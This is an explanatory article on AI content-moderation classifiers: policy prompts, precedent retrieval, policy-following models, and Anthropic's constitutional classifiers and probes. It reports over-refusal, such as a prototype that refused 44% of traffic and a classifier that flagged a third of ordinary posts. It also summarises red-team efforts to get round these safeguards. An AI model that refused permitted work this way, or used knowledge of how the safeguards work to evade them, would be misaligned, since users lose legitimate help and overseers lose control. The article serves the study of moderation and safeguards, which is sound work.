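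A prompt version with sections and bullet points was the most accurate, and a wordy one was the least. Two others, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, were almost equally accurate overall, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but their accuracy differed by category and they gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. Two prompts that are each right 79% of the time could in principle disagree on 42% of posts, if they were never wrong about the same post. A platform that checks only overall accuracy could therefore switch prompts and change the outcome for many users without noticing. Changing the file format from plain text to XML, YAML or JSON also affected accuracy.

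Some of these differences may come from changes in meaning. The original hate policy covered prompts that "incite violence or hatred", while the wordy version covered prompts that "have the potential to incite or provoke" them. The wordy version is broader, so a model that followed it faithfully would flag more prompts and be less accurate against labels based on the original.

In another test, the researchers started from a one-sentence definition of each category and added detail in stages. Average accuracy improved as the policies became more detailed, though not equally in every category. These policies added distinctions that the model could use, whereas the wordy version, which performed poorly, used more words for roughly the same rule.

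Larger models were less sensitive to presentation, but it still affected their results. With the most capable models tested, the bulleted version and one written for human annotators had almost the same average accuracy, but the annotators' version was about five percentage points better on hate. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several plausible versions of a prompt. Posts on which the versions disagree would also be good candidates for human review.

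### How much policy a model can apply

OpenAI's advice on policy length seems to conflict with Cisco's practice. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but that early testing suggests 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 English words) works best. Cisco's harassment constitution has more than 300 lines. At 20 tokens a line, it would be about 6,000 tokens, ten times the top of the range OpenAI suggests.

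When Berlin and Swanda tested models on these constitutions, the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about as often as much larger models did on most labels. Berlin and Swanda conclude that a model's ability to carry out the decision logic matters more than the length of the document. GPT-5.4 Mini applied the constitutions nearly as well as the full GPT-5.4, but the smaller Nano did not.

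Berlin and Swanda's results don't refute OpenAI's advice. They compared the full constitution with a single paragraph, and they measured agreement with another model, not accuracy. They didn't test what OpenAI would recommend, a 500-token version that kept the most important exclusions. That version might have done nearly as well and cost much less, since the operator pays for the model to read the document with every post.

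A policy's exceptions are probably harder for a model to handle than its length. The draft policy on disordered eating excludes recovery posts unless they treat greater thinness as proof of more serious illness. To apply this rule, a model has to find the exclusion and its exception, then check both in the right order. OpenAI advises policy writers to avoid words such as "usually", state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person.

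The order of categories can also matter. Willner and Chakrabarti wrote in early 2024 that models tended to "lose the plot" in longer instructions. They compared the categories in a policy to a series of sieves, where content that fits an early category never reaches the later ones. They therefore put the most common and most important categories first, and specific categories before general ones. They also put exclusions before inclusions. OpenAI's basic template puts inclusions first, but its sample policy on dangerous challenges begins with what is allowed. A platform would have to test the order on its own model.

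Putting several policies in one prompt saves money but reduces accuracy somewhat. OpenAI found "small but meaningful degradations" as it added policies, and suggests shortening each one to between 300 and 600 tokens. Cisco instead runs a separate check for each category's constitution. ShieldGemma also assessed one kind of harm at a time and took the highest score as the overall result. Verdicts can still overlap when each category has its own prompt. When Google ran GPT-4 with ShieldGemma's prompts, GPT-4 classified 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment too. Some of those verdicts may have been reasonable, since a hateful message to one person can also be harassment.

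In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave models definitions to help them recognise slurs that the targeted community has reclaimed. The definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

### Retrieving decided cases

An operator can also show a model how people classified similar posts. A fixed set of examples in the prompt can cover only a few situations, so the software searches a library of past decisions for the posts most similar to the new one. It converts each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the past posts whose embeddings are closest to that of the new post.

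*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version developed at Meta and tested mainly on requests to image generators. For each new request, the system retrieved the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, each with a written explanation. It gave them to a small language model trained to compare a request with such examples. The model's first word was its verdict, and the system used the probability that this word would be "unsafe" as the score.

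The main advantage was that the operator could update the library without retraining the model. When Chen and colleagues trained the system on one dataset and tested it on another, its area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of precision and recall across all thresholds, with a maximum of 1) was only 0.229. After they added a library of 1,691 cases drawn from the new dataset and one other, the score rose to 0.791. They estimate that such an update takes minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

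The test's design may explain part of the improvement. All the unsafe requests came from a collection of prompts for image generators, and all the safe ones were captions from a collection of photographs. The added cases came from the same two collections, so a system could score well by recognising that a new item was written like a photo caption, without judging whether it was harmful.

### Deciding by a vote of precedents

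Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, leave the language model out of the final decision. Their system, built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, works in five steps:

1. A model called NoteCap reads the post, including text in images and speech in videos. It copies out six to eight phrases that may be risky, summarises the main claim, and records the topic, subtopic and type of expression.
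2. An embedding model converts this record into numbers.
3. The system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000.
4. Each case votes for its own label, but only if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold stored with the case. The developers give a higher threshold to cases whose risk is implicit, so these vote only on very similar posts.
5. The label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one whose voting cases are more similar on average wins. If no case qualifies to vote, the post goes to a person.

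Suppose a woman posts a food diary with calorie counts, and the system retrieves five cases instead of 16. The cases and numbers here are invented:

| Decided case | Similarity | Threshold | Label | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food diary with calorie counts and no comment | 0.90 | 0.80 | Allowed | Yes |
| Runner's meal plan with calorie counts | 0.86 | 0.80 | Allowed | Yes |
| Food diary whose author is proud of eating less | 0.84 | 0.82 | Violation | Yes |
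| Joke that hints at skipping meals | 0.83 | 0.90 | Violation | No |
| Video that counts the days of a fast | 0.78 | 0.80 | Violation | No |

The system allows the post by two votes to one. Without the thresholds, it would have flagged the post by three to two. If the platform later banned calorie counts, moderators would relabel the first two cases, and the same post would become a violation by three votes to none without anyone retraining a model or editing a prompt.

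Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 public posts about hostility between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four risk levels. They used 40,000 posts for training and the case library, and split the rest between calibration and testing. They then simulated a policy change by adding four exemptions, including one for factual discussion of one individual and one for expressions of sadness without hostility. This changed the correct labels of 10,000 posts.

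The table shows recall averaged over the four levels. Precision followed a similar pattern.

| Method | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Retrieved examples with their old labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Model trained on the labels | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |

The small drop for CaseLaw is good evidence that relabelling cases can transfer a new policy to a classifier. The comparison with the trained model is less informative, because that model seems not to have been retrained on the new labels. A fifth of the labels changed, so a system that was right on 77% of posts and kept applying the old policy would be right on about 62%, plus a few posts that it had got wrong under the old labels. The trained model's 65.6% is close to that. The result for Class-RAG looks similar even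 though the operator can edit its library, perhaps because its trained classifier kept applying the old policy regardless of the retrieved cases.

CaseLaw's evaluation also left out work that a platform would have to do. About 8,000 cases in the library needed new labels, assuming the changes were spread evenly, and moderators had already labelled every post under both policies. In normal use, moderators would have to find the affected cases before relabelling them. Lu and colleagues suggest searching by keyword and by similarity to a few typical posts. They first trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts, so their description of the method as "training-free" applies only to later policy changes.

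Much of the accuracy seems to depend on NoteCap. On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, recall for unsafe posts was 65% when the system compared the original content, 73% with ordinary summaries and 85% with NoteCap. General language models in the same role were also less stable. When the researchers ran each of three models five times, the five nearest cases changed for 8% to 23% of posts, depending on the model and the type of post, whereas they never changed with NoteCap.

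This dependence limits which policies a relabelled library can express. If NoteCap had learned to leave calorie counts out of its records, the system could not distinguish posts with calorie counts from posts without them, even after relabelling.

### When precedents do better than rules

Precedents work best when moderators can recognise a violation more reliably than they can describe it. The boundary between "low" and "medium" hostility depends on tone, and 40,000 decisions show more about where a platform draws it than a few sentences can. This may explain much of the gap between CaseLaw and the model that had only the policy in its prompt. But that model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, so the result doesn't show how well a stronger model would have done with a detailed rule document.

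A library also needs many consistent decisions. CaseLaw's F1, averaged over the labels, was 64% with 1,000 cases and reached 84% only with all 40,000. For a new category or a new kind of post, a written rule is the better starting point because it can apply from the first day.

Rules also work better than past decisions when small differences decide the outcome. The dietitian's video replays a harmful video to criticise it, so the two are very similar and the nearest precedents might all be violations. A written exclusion for clinical education states which difference matters. Creators can also read a rule before they post, which isn't practical with 40,000 cases.

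A platform can give a language model both the rule document and the most similar past decisions. The rules would cover new situations, and the decisions would show how broadly to interpret words such as "severe". If the two conflict, somebody has to decide whether the past decisions were wrong or the rule is badly written.

### How a skewed library distorts the vote

If a library has eight safe cases for every violation, about 14 of the 16 cases retrieved for a post that resembles both kinds equally would be safe. When Lu and colleagues made the largest label in their library eight times as common as the smallest, average F1 fell from 84% to 69%, and recall for the worst-performing label fell from 77% to 51%.

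Most posts are harmless, so platforms that simply save what they see will tend to build skewed libraries. Lu and colleagues recommend balancing the labels, but a library that is half violations may produce too many false positives on a platform where one post in a hundred is a violation. Developers can offset this by calibrating the thresholds on realistic traffic.

Near-duplicates cause a similar distortion. If 16 people repost the same recovery video and a moderator mistakenly labels every copy a violation, that one mistake can account for all 16 votes on the next similar video. Average F1 fell to 70% when three-quarters of the cases in the library had a near-duplicate.

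Errors can also build up over time. CaseLaw's developers add new cases in batches from the system's moderation logs, once human reviewers agree with at least 95% of the labels in a sample. A batch of 10,000 could therefore include about 500 wrong labels. These would do little harm if they were spread across many kinds of content, but if most of them concerned recovery diaries, the system would treat them as precedents for removing more recovery diaries.

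Even a balanced and carefully checked library reflects the values of the people who made the earlier decisions. Suppose a platform consults people who have recovered from eating disorders and adopts their rule against calorie counts. Its library would still contain years of decisions that allowed calorie counts, and the votes would keep favouring that outcome until moderators had relabelled enough of those cases.

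## Training a model to follow whatever policy it is given

A trained model has no library of cases to relabel, and putting the policy in its prompt doesn't guarantee that it uses the text. Suppose a developer includes the same platform policy in every training prompt. Posts that praise fasting are always labeled "violation", so the model can learn to give them that label without using the policy. The developer would find out only when someone edited the policy and the verdicts stayed the same.

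In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) found signs of this in DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained to apply policies supplied at run time. They took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and reran the classifier, so all of the content should have passed. DynaGuard's verdict changed to safe in only 36% of cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, and 82% for Qwen3-4B when it reasoned first. But when the researchers deleted the whole policy, the models called nearly everything safe. DynaGuard seems to have responded more to the presence of a list of rules than to their content.

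The comparison may make the general model look better than it is. With the full policy, Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 27%, against 57% for DynaGuard, so it may have tended to answer "safe" from the start. Li and colleagues were also presenting a rival classifier. But a 36% success rate is still poor for a model meant to follow the policy.

### Training on policies that contradict each other

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, which they described in December 2025, using a method they call Contradictory Example Training. Each training example consists of a policy, a piece of content and the label that the policy gives it. The same content appears repeatedly under different policies, often with a different label, so that memorised labels are useless.

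For example, take an invented post: "Day three of my water fast. Two kilos gone and I've never felt better."

| Policy | Label |
|---|---|
| Flag any post whose author describes going without food for more than a day, for whatever reason. | 1 (violation) |
| Flag only posts that tell other people to go without food. Authors may describe their own fasts. | 0 (no violation) |

A model that has learned either to flag fasting posts or to leave personal stories alone gets one of the two examples wrong. The policies used in training don't have to be sensible, but each must give a clear answer.

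The team wrote a moderate "seed" policy for each of seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity (defined as incivility towards other people in a conversation). They then made four variants of each, from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing prohibited categories and exceptions. For some areas, they also made three to five small variants of each of these five policies, for instance by removing one protected group from a hate speech policy without changing the rest. This gave each of those areas about 15 to 25 policies, each with its own labels for the same content.

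If a post violates three of an area's five main policies, a model that ignores the policy it is given can label the post correctly under at most three of them. But an explicit death threat probably violates all five, so a model can memorise its label without using the policy. How strongly training pushes the model to use the policy therefore depends on how many posts change label from one policy to another, which Chakrabarti and colleagues don't report.

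Because the policies range from permissive to strict, a model might also learn a cruder shortcut. It could estimate how extreme a post is and how strict the policy sounds, then compare the two without working out what the policy covers. The small variants make this harder, since removing one protected group hardly changes how strict a policy sounds, but the team made them for only some of the areas.

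### Binocular Labeling

Contradictory examples don't help if the policies are vague. Under a policy against "harmful diet content", the model could fall back on whatever it already associates with harm. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore wanted policies so clear that independent readers would reach the same verdicts. They avoided rules that required checking whether a claim was true or guessing what an author intended. This would have ruled out the intent label in the draft policy on disordered eating, so a platform shouldn't assume that CoPE could apply it.

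To find unclear wording, they used a procedure they call Binocular Labeling:

1. A person writes a policy, and a language model (Claude 3 Opus) rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same content under both versions.
3. People review only the items on which the two labels differ, and keep the label that fits the original policy better.
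4. The team revises the policy to clear up whatever caused the differences, then repeats the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.

This saved the team from labelling most of the content by hand. But the procedure measures how consistent one tool's labels are across two wordings, not how well independent readers agree. Like Cisco's repair loop, it also leaves shared mistakes unreviewed, in this case those that appear under both wordings. Cisco at least compares models from different companies.

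### How well CoPE did

The team built CoPE on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, by training a small set of additional parameters called a LoRA adapter. CoPE outputs a single character, 1 or 0. The table shows F1 for CoPE and four other models. A dash means that Chakrabarti and colleagues left out a model because its fixed categories didn't cover that area.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma 9B |
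|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own test set | 91% | 87% | 73% | 74% | 80% |
| Hate speech, Ethos (outside test set) | 84% | 84% | 74% | 83% | 82% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% | 49% | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 64% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 70% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 50% | – | 52% |

The paper claims strong results in all seven areas but gives no scores for violent threats or drug sales. GPT-4o scored only 30% on harassment because it found just 17% of the violations, although everything it flagged was a violation.

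Chakrabarti and colleagues built their own test sets from randomly selected content and policy variants that they had held out of training. But the held-out policies came from the same seed policies as the training ones, so the results show that CoPE can handle a new version of a hate speech policy but don't establish whether it can handle a policy on an unfamiliar subject. The test labels also came from the same process as the training labels, so CoPE could have learned how that process treats borderline content, while GPT-4o had only the policy. On Ethos, an outside dataset, CoPE only tied with GPT-4o and beat Llama Guard 3, which has fixed categories, by one point.

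Chakrabarti and Willner, two of the authors, run Zentropi, the company that offers CoPE. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, a model description from May 2026, introduces a successor built on a newer Gemma model and reports scores in all seven areas on policies not used in training. The successor's average F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the original CoPE, 0.78 for GPT-5.4, and 0.76 for the Gemma model without the special training. The original CoPE had the highest score on violence, 0.76, but scored 0.68 on drugs, well behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.87. The policies and labels were again the company's own, and even on these the training improved the underlying model's average by only about five points.

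### A classifier that reasons about the policy

gpt-oss-safeguard takes the same two inputs as CoPE but reasons before it gives a verdict. OpenAI released it in October 2025 in two sizes, named 120b and 20b after their approximate number of parameters in billions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), reasoning helps the models generalise to newly written policies and lets developers see how they reached a decision. If the model passed the fasting post because the policy allows authors to describe their own fasts, a developer who disliked the result would know which sentence to change.

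OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy supplied. A developer should therefore check that a rule cited in the reasoning is actually in the policy before rewriting that rule.

OpenAI has given only an outline of how it trained gpt-oss-safeguard, which it describes as an open version of an approach it developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. It trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when the label it gave content under a policy matched the judgment of human experts. Neither the announcement nor the technical report describes the policies and examples, or indicates whether the same content appeared under opposing policies, as it did in CoPE's training.

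### Multi-policy accuracy

OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once. It measured multi-policy accuracy, the share of test items that a model labels correctly under every policy. It also reported F1 on two public datasets: a moderation set it released in 2022, and ToxicChat, which consists of questions people asked an open-source chatbot.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
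|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 20b model led gpt-5-thinking by only 0.4 percentage points, and gpt-5-thinking was slightly better on ToxicChat, though OpenAI called it especially surprising that such small models outperformed it. The effect of the training is clearer in the comparison with the ordinary gpt-oss models, because gpt-oss-safeguard started from them. Multi-policy accuracy rose by 14 points for the larger model and 11 or 12 for the smaller.

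The same classifier could produce both a score of 46% and an F1 of about 80%. Suppose it classifies 1,000 posts under one policy, and 200 of them violate it. The classifier catches 160, misses 40 and wrongly flags 30 others. Its F1 is 82%, and 93% of its decisions are correct. If it does equally well under each of ten policies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten decisions on a post are correct is 0.93 to the tenth power, or 48%.

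This is only an illustration, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies in its test and real mistakes tend to fall on the same difficult posts. The low score matters more to a platform that needs to know every rule a post breaks than to one that runs a single policy at a time, which can pay more attention to F1.

OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. First, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, so a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. Second, reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run on everything a large platform publishes. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of total computing power on safety reasoning.

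For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. This uses much less compute, but violations that the small classifiers miss never reach Safety Reasoner. If the small classifiers forward 90% of violations and Safety Reasoner catches 90% of those, the system catches 81%.

### Tests on policies the models had not seen

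*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, is the strongest outside test of these models so far. It contains 3,000 policies, three of increasing difficulty for each of 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Models must list every rule that a conversation breaks. The first policy has about 16 rules that a model can apply separately. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The third has about 33 rules of the same kinds, rewritten around fictional concepts that the policy defines, so a model can't rely on what it already associates with harm.

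The table shows how often a model's list was exactly right. In the lower rows, the model judged one rule at a time, and the researchers had already gathered the parts of the policy relevant to that rule.

| Method and model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy: GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Whole policy: gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
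| One rule at a time: GPT-5.5 | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| One rule at a time: gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| One rule at a time: DynaGuard-8B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Exact match is as strict a measure as multi-policy accuracy, but that strictness doesn't fully account for the 2.0%. Zhang and colleagues found that, on the policies with exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the reference labels disagreed on 52% of the rules that at least one of them marked as broken. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 15%.

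gpt-oss-safeguard did far better with one rule at a time, so much of its difficulty seems to lie in finding which rules affect one another in a long policy. A platform could do that part in advance. For the draft on disordered eating, it could ask separately about each required element and each exclusion, including the exclusion's own exceptions, and let ordinary software combine the answers. The disadvantage is cost, since a policy with 29 rules would need 29 requests for every post. And even this didn't help much with the fictional concepts, where GPT-5.5 also did badly.

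Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote among models set the reference labels. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the results they checked, but some apparent failures may be errors in the labels. The models that built the test included earlier versions of GPT and Claude, which could give GPT-5.5 an advantage over the specialised classifiers.

Other tests from 2026 suggest that developers' own benchmarks exaggerate how well their models adapt. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Some of their training examples keep the record of an agent's actions and change the policy, much as CoPE's do, while others keep the policy and change the record. Their 4B model was right 89% of the time on their own test and 72% on DynaBench, the benchmark that accompanied DynaGuard.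 DynaGuard-8B scored 80% on DynaBench and 64% on their test. Some of the gap comes from the change of subject between conversations and agents' actions, but a policy-following classifier is supposed to handle such changes.

A more direct test is to keep the content fixed, change the policy and count how often the verdict changes correctly. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes such a score for images. Before relying on a model, a platform could have it classify the same food diaries under its current policy and under one that bans calorie counts.

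General models have also become hard for specialised classifiers to beat. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on policies from 20 categories kept out of training. The general model Gemma 4 26B had the highest F1, at 88.8%. The paper's own much smaller model, which comes from the bank Capital One and is different from the other model called AdaGuard, scored 88.2%. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 86.7% with low reasoning effort but only 77.7% with high effort, while its average response time rose from 8 seconds to 63.

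More reasoning can help when rules depend on one another. In the SafePyramid test, higher reasoning effort made little difference to GPT-5.5's score on independent rules, but raised it by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and 14.5 points on policies with fictional concepts. The scoring also gives credit for near matches. An operator might therefore reserve high effort for complicated policies, after checking that it helps the particular model.

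None of these three tests used ordinary social media posts labelled by people. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, including 1,000 chosen at random. They gave Bluesky's policy to general models and to Shieldstral, a policy-following classifier with three billion parameters. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Shieldstral* that a model this small could match or outperform much larger ones with fixed categories.

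The human labellers judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, but Shieldstral flagged 34% of all of them, and its F1 was 0.13. The general Mistral model it was based on flagged about 10% and scored 0.35, while Gemini 3.5, the best model in the test, scored 0.60. These F1 scores are imprecise because so few posts were unsafe, but a classifier that flags a third of ordinary posts is unusable by itself. Majumdar and colleagues did not test CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard, so the result may not apply to them. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Shieldstral and the general Mistral model both scored 0.91, so a platform that tested them only on such posts would have seen no difference between them.

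## Training one fixed set of rules into a classifier

A company that enforces the same rules for months can train them into a classifier, and may then not need a model that can follow any policy. The classifier runs without a rule document in its prompt. Anthropic uses this method to stop its chatbot Claude from helping people make weapons. It writes the rules in ordinary language, has a language model turn them into labelled examples, and trains a classifier on those examples.

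### Two forerunners

Anthropic had earlier used written principles to train a chatbot's own answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmful answers with about ten principles. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, then repeated this with other principles. The researchers trained the chatbot on the final versions. Next, a model compared pairs of new answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a scoring model, and rewarded the chatbot for answers that scored well.

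Bai and colleagues describe this as distilling a language model's "interpretations" of the principles. The chatbot therefore learned a model's reading of the principles, which could differ from what their writers meant. Bai and colleagues also called their choice of principles "fairly ad hoc" and thought more stakeholders should refine them. Collective Constitutional AI later attempted this with members of the public.

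A year later, Meta built a classifier for chatbot conversations. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) started from six categories of harm, such as criminal planning and sexual content. Meta's in-house experts labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses, and the team trained a model with seven billion parameters on three-quarters of them. Only 89 of the prompts concerned suicide or self-harm, so a proportional split would leave about 67 for training and 22 for testing.

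Developers could put other categories in Llama Guard's prompt, as they now can with policy-following classifiers, but it had learned Meta's rules from its training labels. Under one of these rules, any response to a user who said they intended to harm themselves was a violation if it lacked links to health resources, even if it was entirely supportive. A chatbot that first asked whether the user was safe, without including links, would have broken this rule.

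### From one sentence to many examples

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used written rules to label the examples, so nobody had to do it by hand. Their rules, which they call a constitution, consist of a restricted list and a permitted list. In the version for chemical weapons, the restricted list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising chemicals that an international treaty controls. The permitted list is much longer and includes school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking.

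The permitted list also includes crimes that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as counterfeiting money. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help with those either, but this classifier has to learn a rule about chemical weapons rather than a general idea of wrongdoing. Other permitted entries use words from the restricted list in harmless contexts, such as purifying natural gas or getting into a college laboratory. These should make the classifier less likely to react to the words alone.

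Suppose a bookshop has a chatbot with one rule: "Do not reveal who committed the crime in a detective novel."

1. The developers expand the rule into two lists. The restricted list might include naming the culprit and confirming a customer's guess. The permitted list might include describing the opening chapters and recommending similar books.
2. A language model writes questions for every entry on both lists. For each question, it then writes some answers that break the rule and some that don't. Anthropic uses a model without safety training for this, since an ordinary chatbot might refuse to write the violations. Another model removes any refusals that still occur.
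3. Software and language models vary the examples through translation, paraphrase, changes to the chatbot's instructions and known ways of disguising a request. The label stays the same.
4. The developers add ordinary questions and answers from a separate pool. Anthropic collected its pool through contractors instead of using customers' conversations.

The questions might include these:

| Question | Where it comes from | Label |
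|---|---|---|
| Who turns out to be the killer? | Restricted list | Restricted |
| I only have fifty pages left, so just tell me who did it. | Paraphrase | Restricted |
| Qui est l'assassin ? | Translation | Restricted |
| Where does the story take place? | Permitted list | Permitted |
| Who was the killer whale in that documentary? | Permitted list, similar words | Permitted |
| Can you write a fake review to hurt this author's sales? | Permitted list, different kind of harm | Permitted |
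| How long should I boil an egg? | Pool of ordinary questions | Permitted |

The permitted examples also help the classifier catch violations. Developers usually set the threshold so that false positives stay below some limit. If a classifier gives high scores to harmless questions about the plot, developers have to raise the threshold, and the classifier then misses more spoilers. When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples generated from the permitted list but kept the pool of ordinary examples, the classifier became much worse at catching violations under the same limits. Early experiments also suggested that developers could reduce false positives further by finding the harmless topics that one version wrongly blocked, adding them to the permitted list and retraining.

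The method has no step at which people would notice an ambiguous rule. Suppose the language model writes the question "Is the sister still alive at the end?" Knowing that the sister dies might rule her out as the killer, or it might reveal nothing. If the model labels the question as permitted, every translation and paraphrase will inherit that label, so the generated data would contain a hundred examples with the same debatable label. Human annotators might have disagreed about the question and exposed the ambiguity.

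### Scoring an answer as the chatbot writes it

The 2025 system used one classifier to check what the user wrote and another to check Claude's answer as it appeared. People expect a chatbot to start replying at once, so the output classifier couldn't wait for the complete answer. It gave a new score after every token, and the system stopped the answer if a score exceeded the threshold.

In training, each answer has only one label, which applies to the whole text. The classifier has to predict that label from the part written so far. Sharma and colleagues calculated the prediction at position *t* from the raw scores *s* up to that point:

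*p*(t) = (1 − ω) × *s*(t) + ω × the highest score so far

Training began with ω at 0, so the prediction at each position was that position's raw score, which kept training stable. By three-quarters of the way through, ω had risen to 1, so the prediction was the highest raw score so far. This matches actual use, where the system can't restart an answer it has stopped. If the raw scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the prediction at the third position is 0.3 when ω is 0, 0.5 when ω is 0.5, and 0.7 when ω is 1.

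Sharma and colleagues also found that they got the best results by starting from a base model, which has learned from large amounts of text but has not been trained as an assistant. Models that Anthropic had trained to be harmless did worse, probably because they had learned a broader definition of harm. For example, such a model might classify every discussion of explosives as harmful, even though the rule covered only chemical weapons. A developer who wants a classifier to apply an unusual rule may therefore do better with a model that has had less safety training.

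On 5,000 conversations from Claude's ordinary traffic, the system refused about 19 more than Claude did by itself, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues also tried prompting the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the same job, but it cost more and refused more conversations. The basic prompt described the rule in general terms and left out the two lists, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model prompted with the full rule document would have done.

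The paper's title refers to thousands of hours of adversarial testing, in which people tried to get round an earlier prototype of the safeguard. That prototype refused about 44% of Claude's traffic, far too much for normal use. The version with the 0.38% figure had only automated tests.

### What changed in 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, kept the training on generated examples but changed what the classifiers examine and when they run.

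First, they replaced the two separate classifiers with one that judges the answer together with the conversation. In the bookshop, "It was the gardener" is harmless if the customer asked who planted the roses in chapter two, but a spoiler if the customer asked who did it. A classifier that reads only the answer can't distinguish the two cases. The change made the system harder to bypass, but it cost 50% more because a larger model had to check every answer.

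They reduced the computation needed by putting a smaller classifier in front to pick out suspicious exchanges for the larger model, much as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. A false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't block the user, so the smaller classifier can raise a fair number of them as long as it rarely misses a violation. This version used 5.4 times less computation than the single classifier, though much of the reduction came from newer models and better engineering.

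Finally, they replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. When a language model writes, it calculates large sets of numbers called activations at every step. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Claude has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

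Answers that start out harmless made the probe harder to train. Suppose two answers begin with the same description of a country house, and only one goes on to name the killer. The labels apply to whole answers, so ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, even though the opening reveals nothing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each position in an answer a weight proportional to exp(*z*/τ), where *z* is the probe's score there and τ is fixed at 1. (A positive *z* means that a violation is more likely than not.) A position with a score of 2 then counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −3. This weighting barely penalizes the probe for giving the opening a low score, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless answer. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't stop an answer.

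If the probe's score is high enough, the larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4 give a combined score of −0.7, or a probability of 33%. The probe alone would have given 88%. The combination did better than either part, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

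The table compares the four designs. Costs are relative to the team's own rebuilt version of the 2025 system.

| Design | Cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

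Over a month of Claude's traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. The system would refuse about 0.05% of all exchanges. Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get round this final design and found no method that worked on all eight test questions. However, experts outside the testing programme did defeat the design that had no probe.

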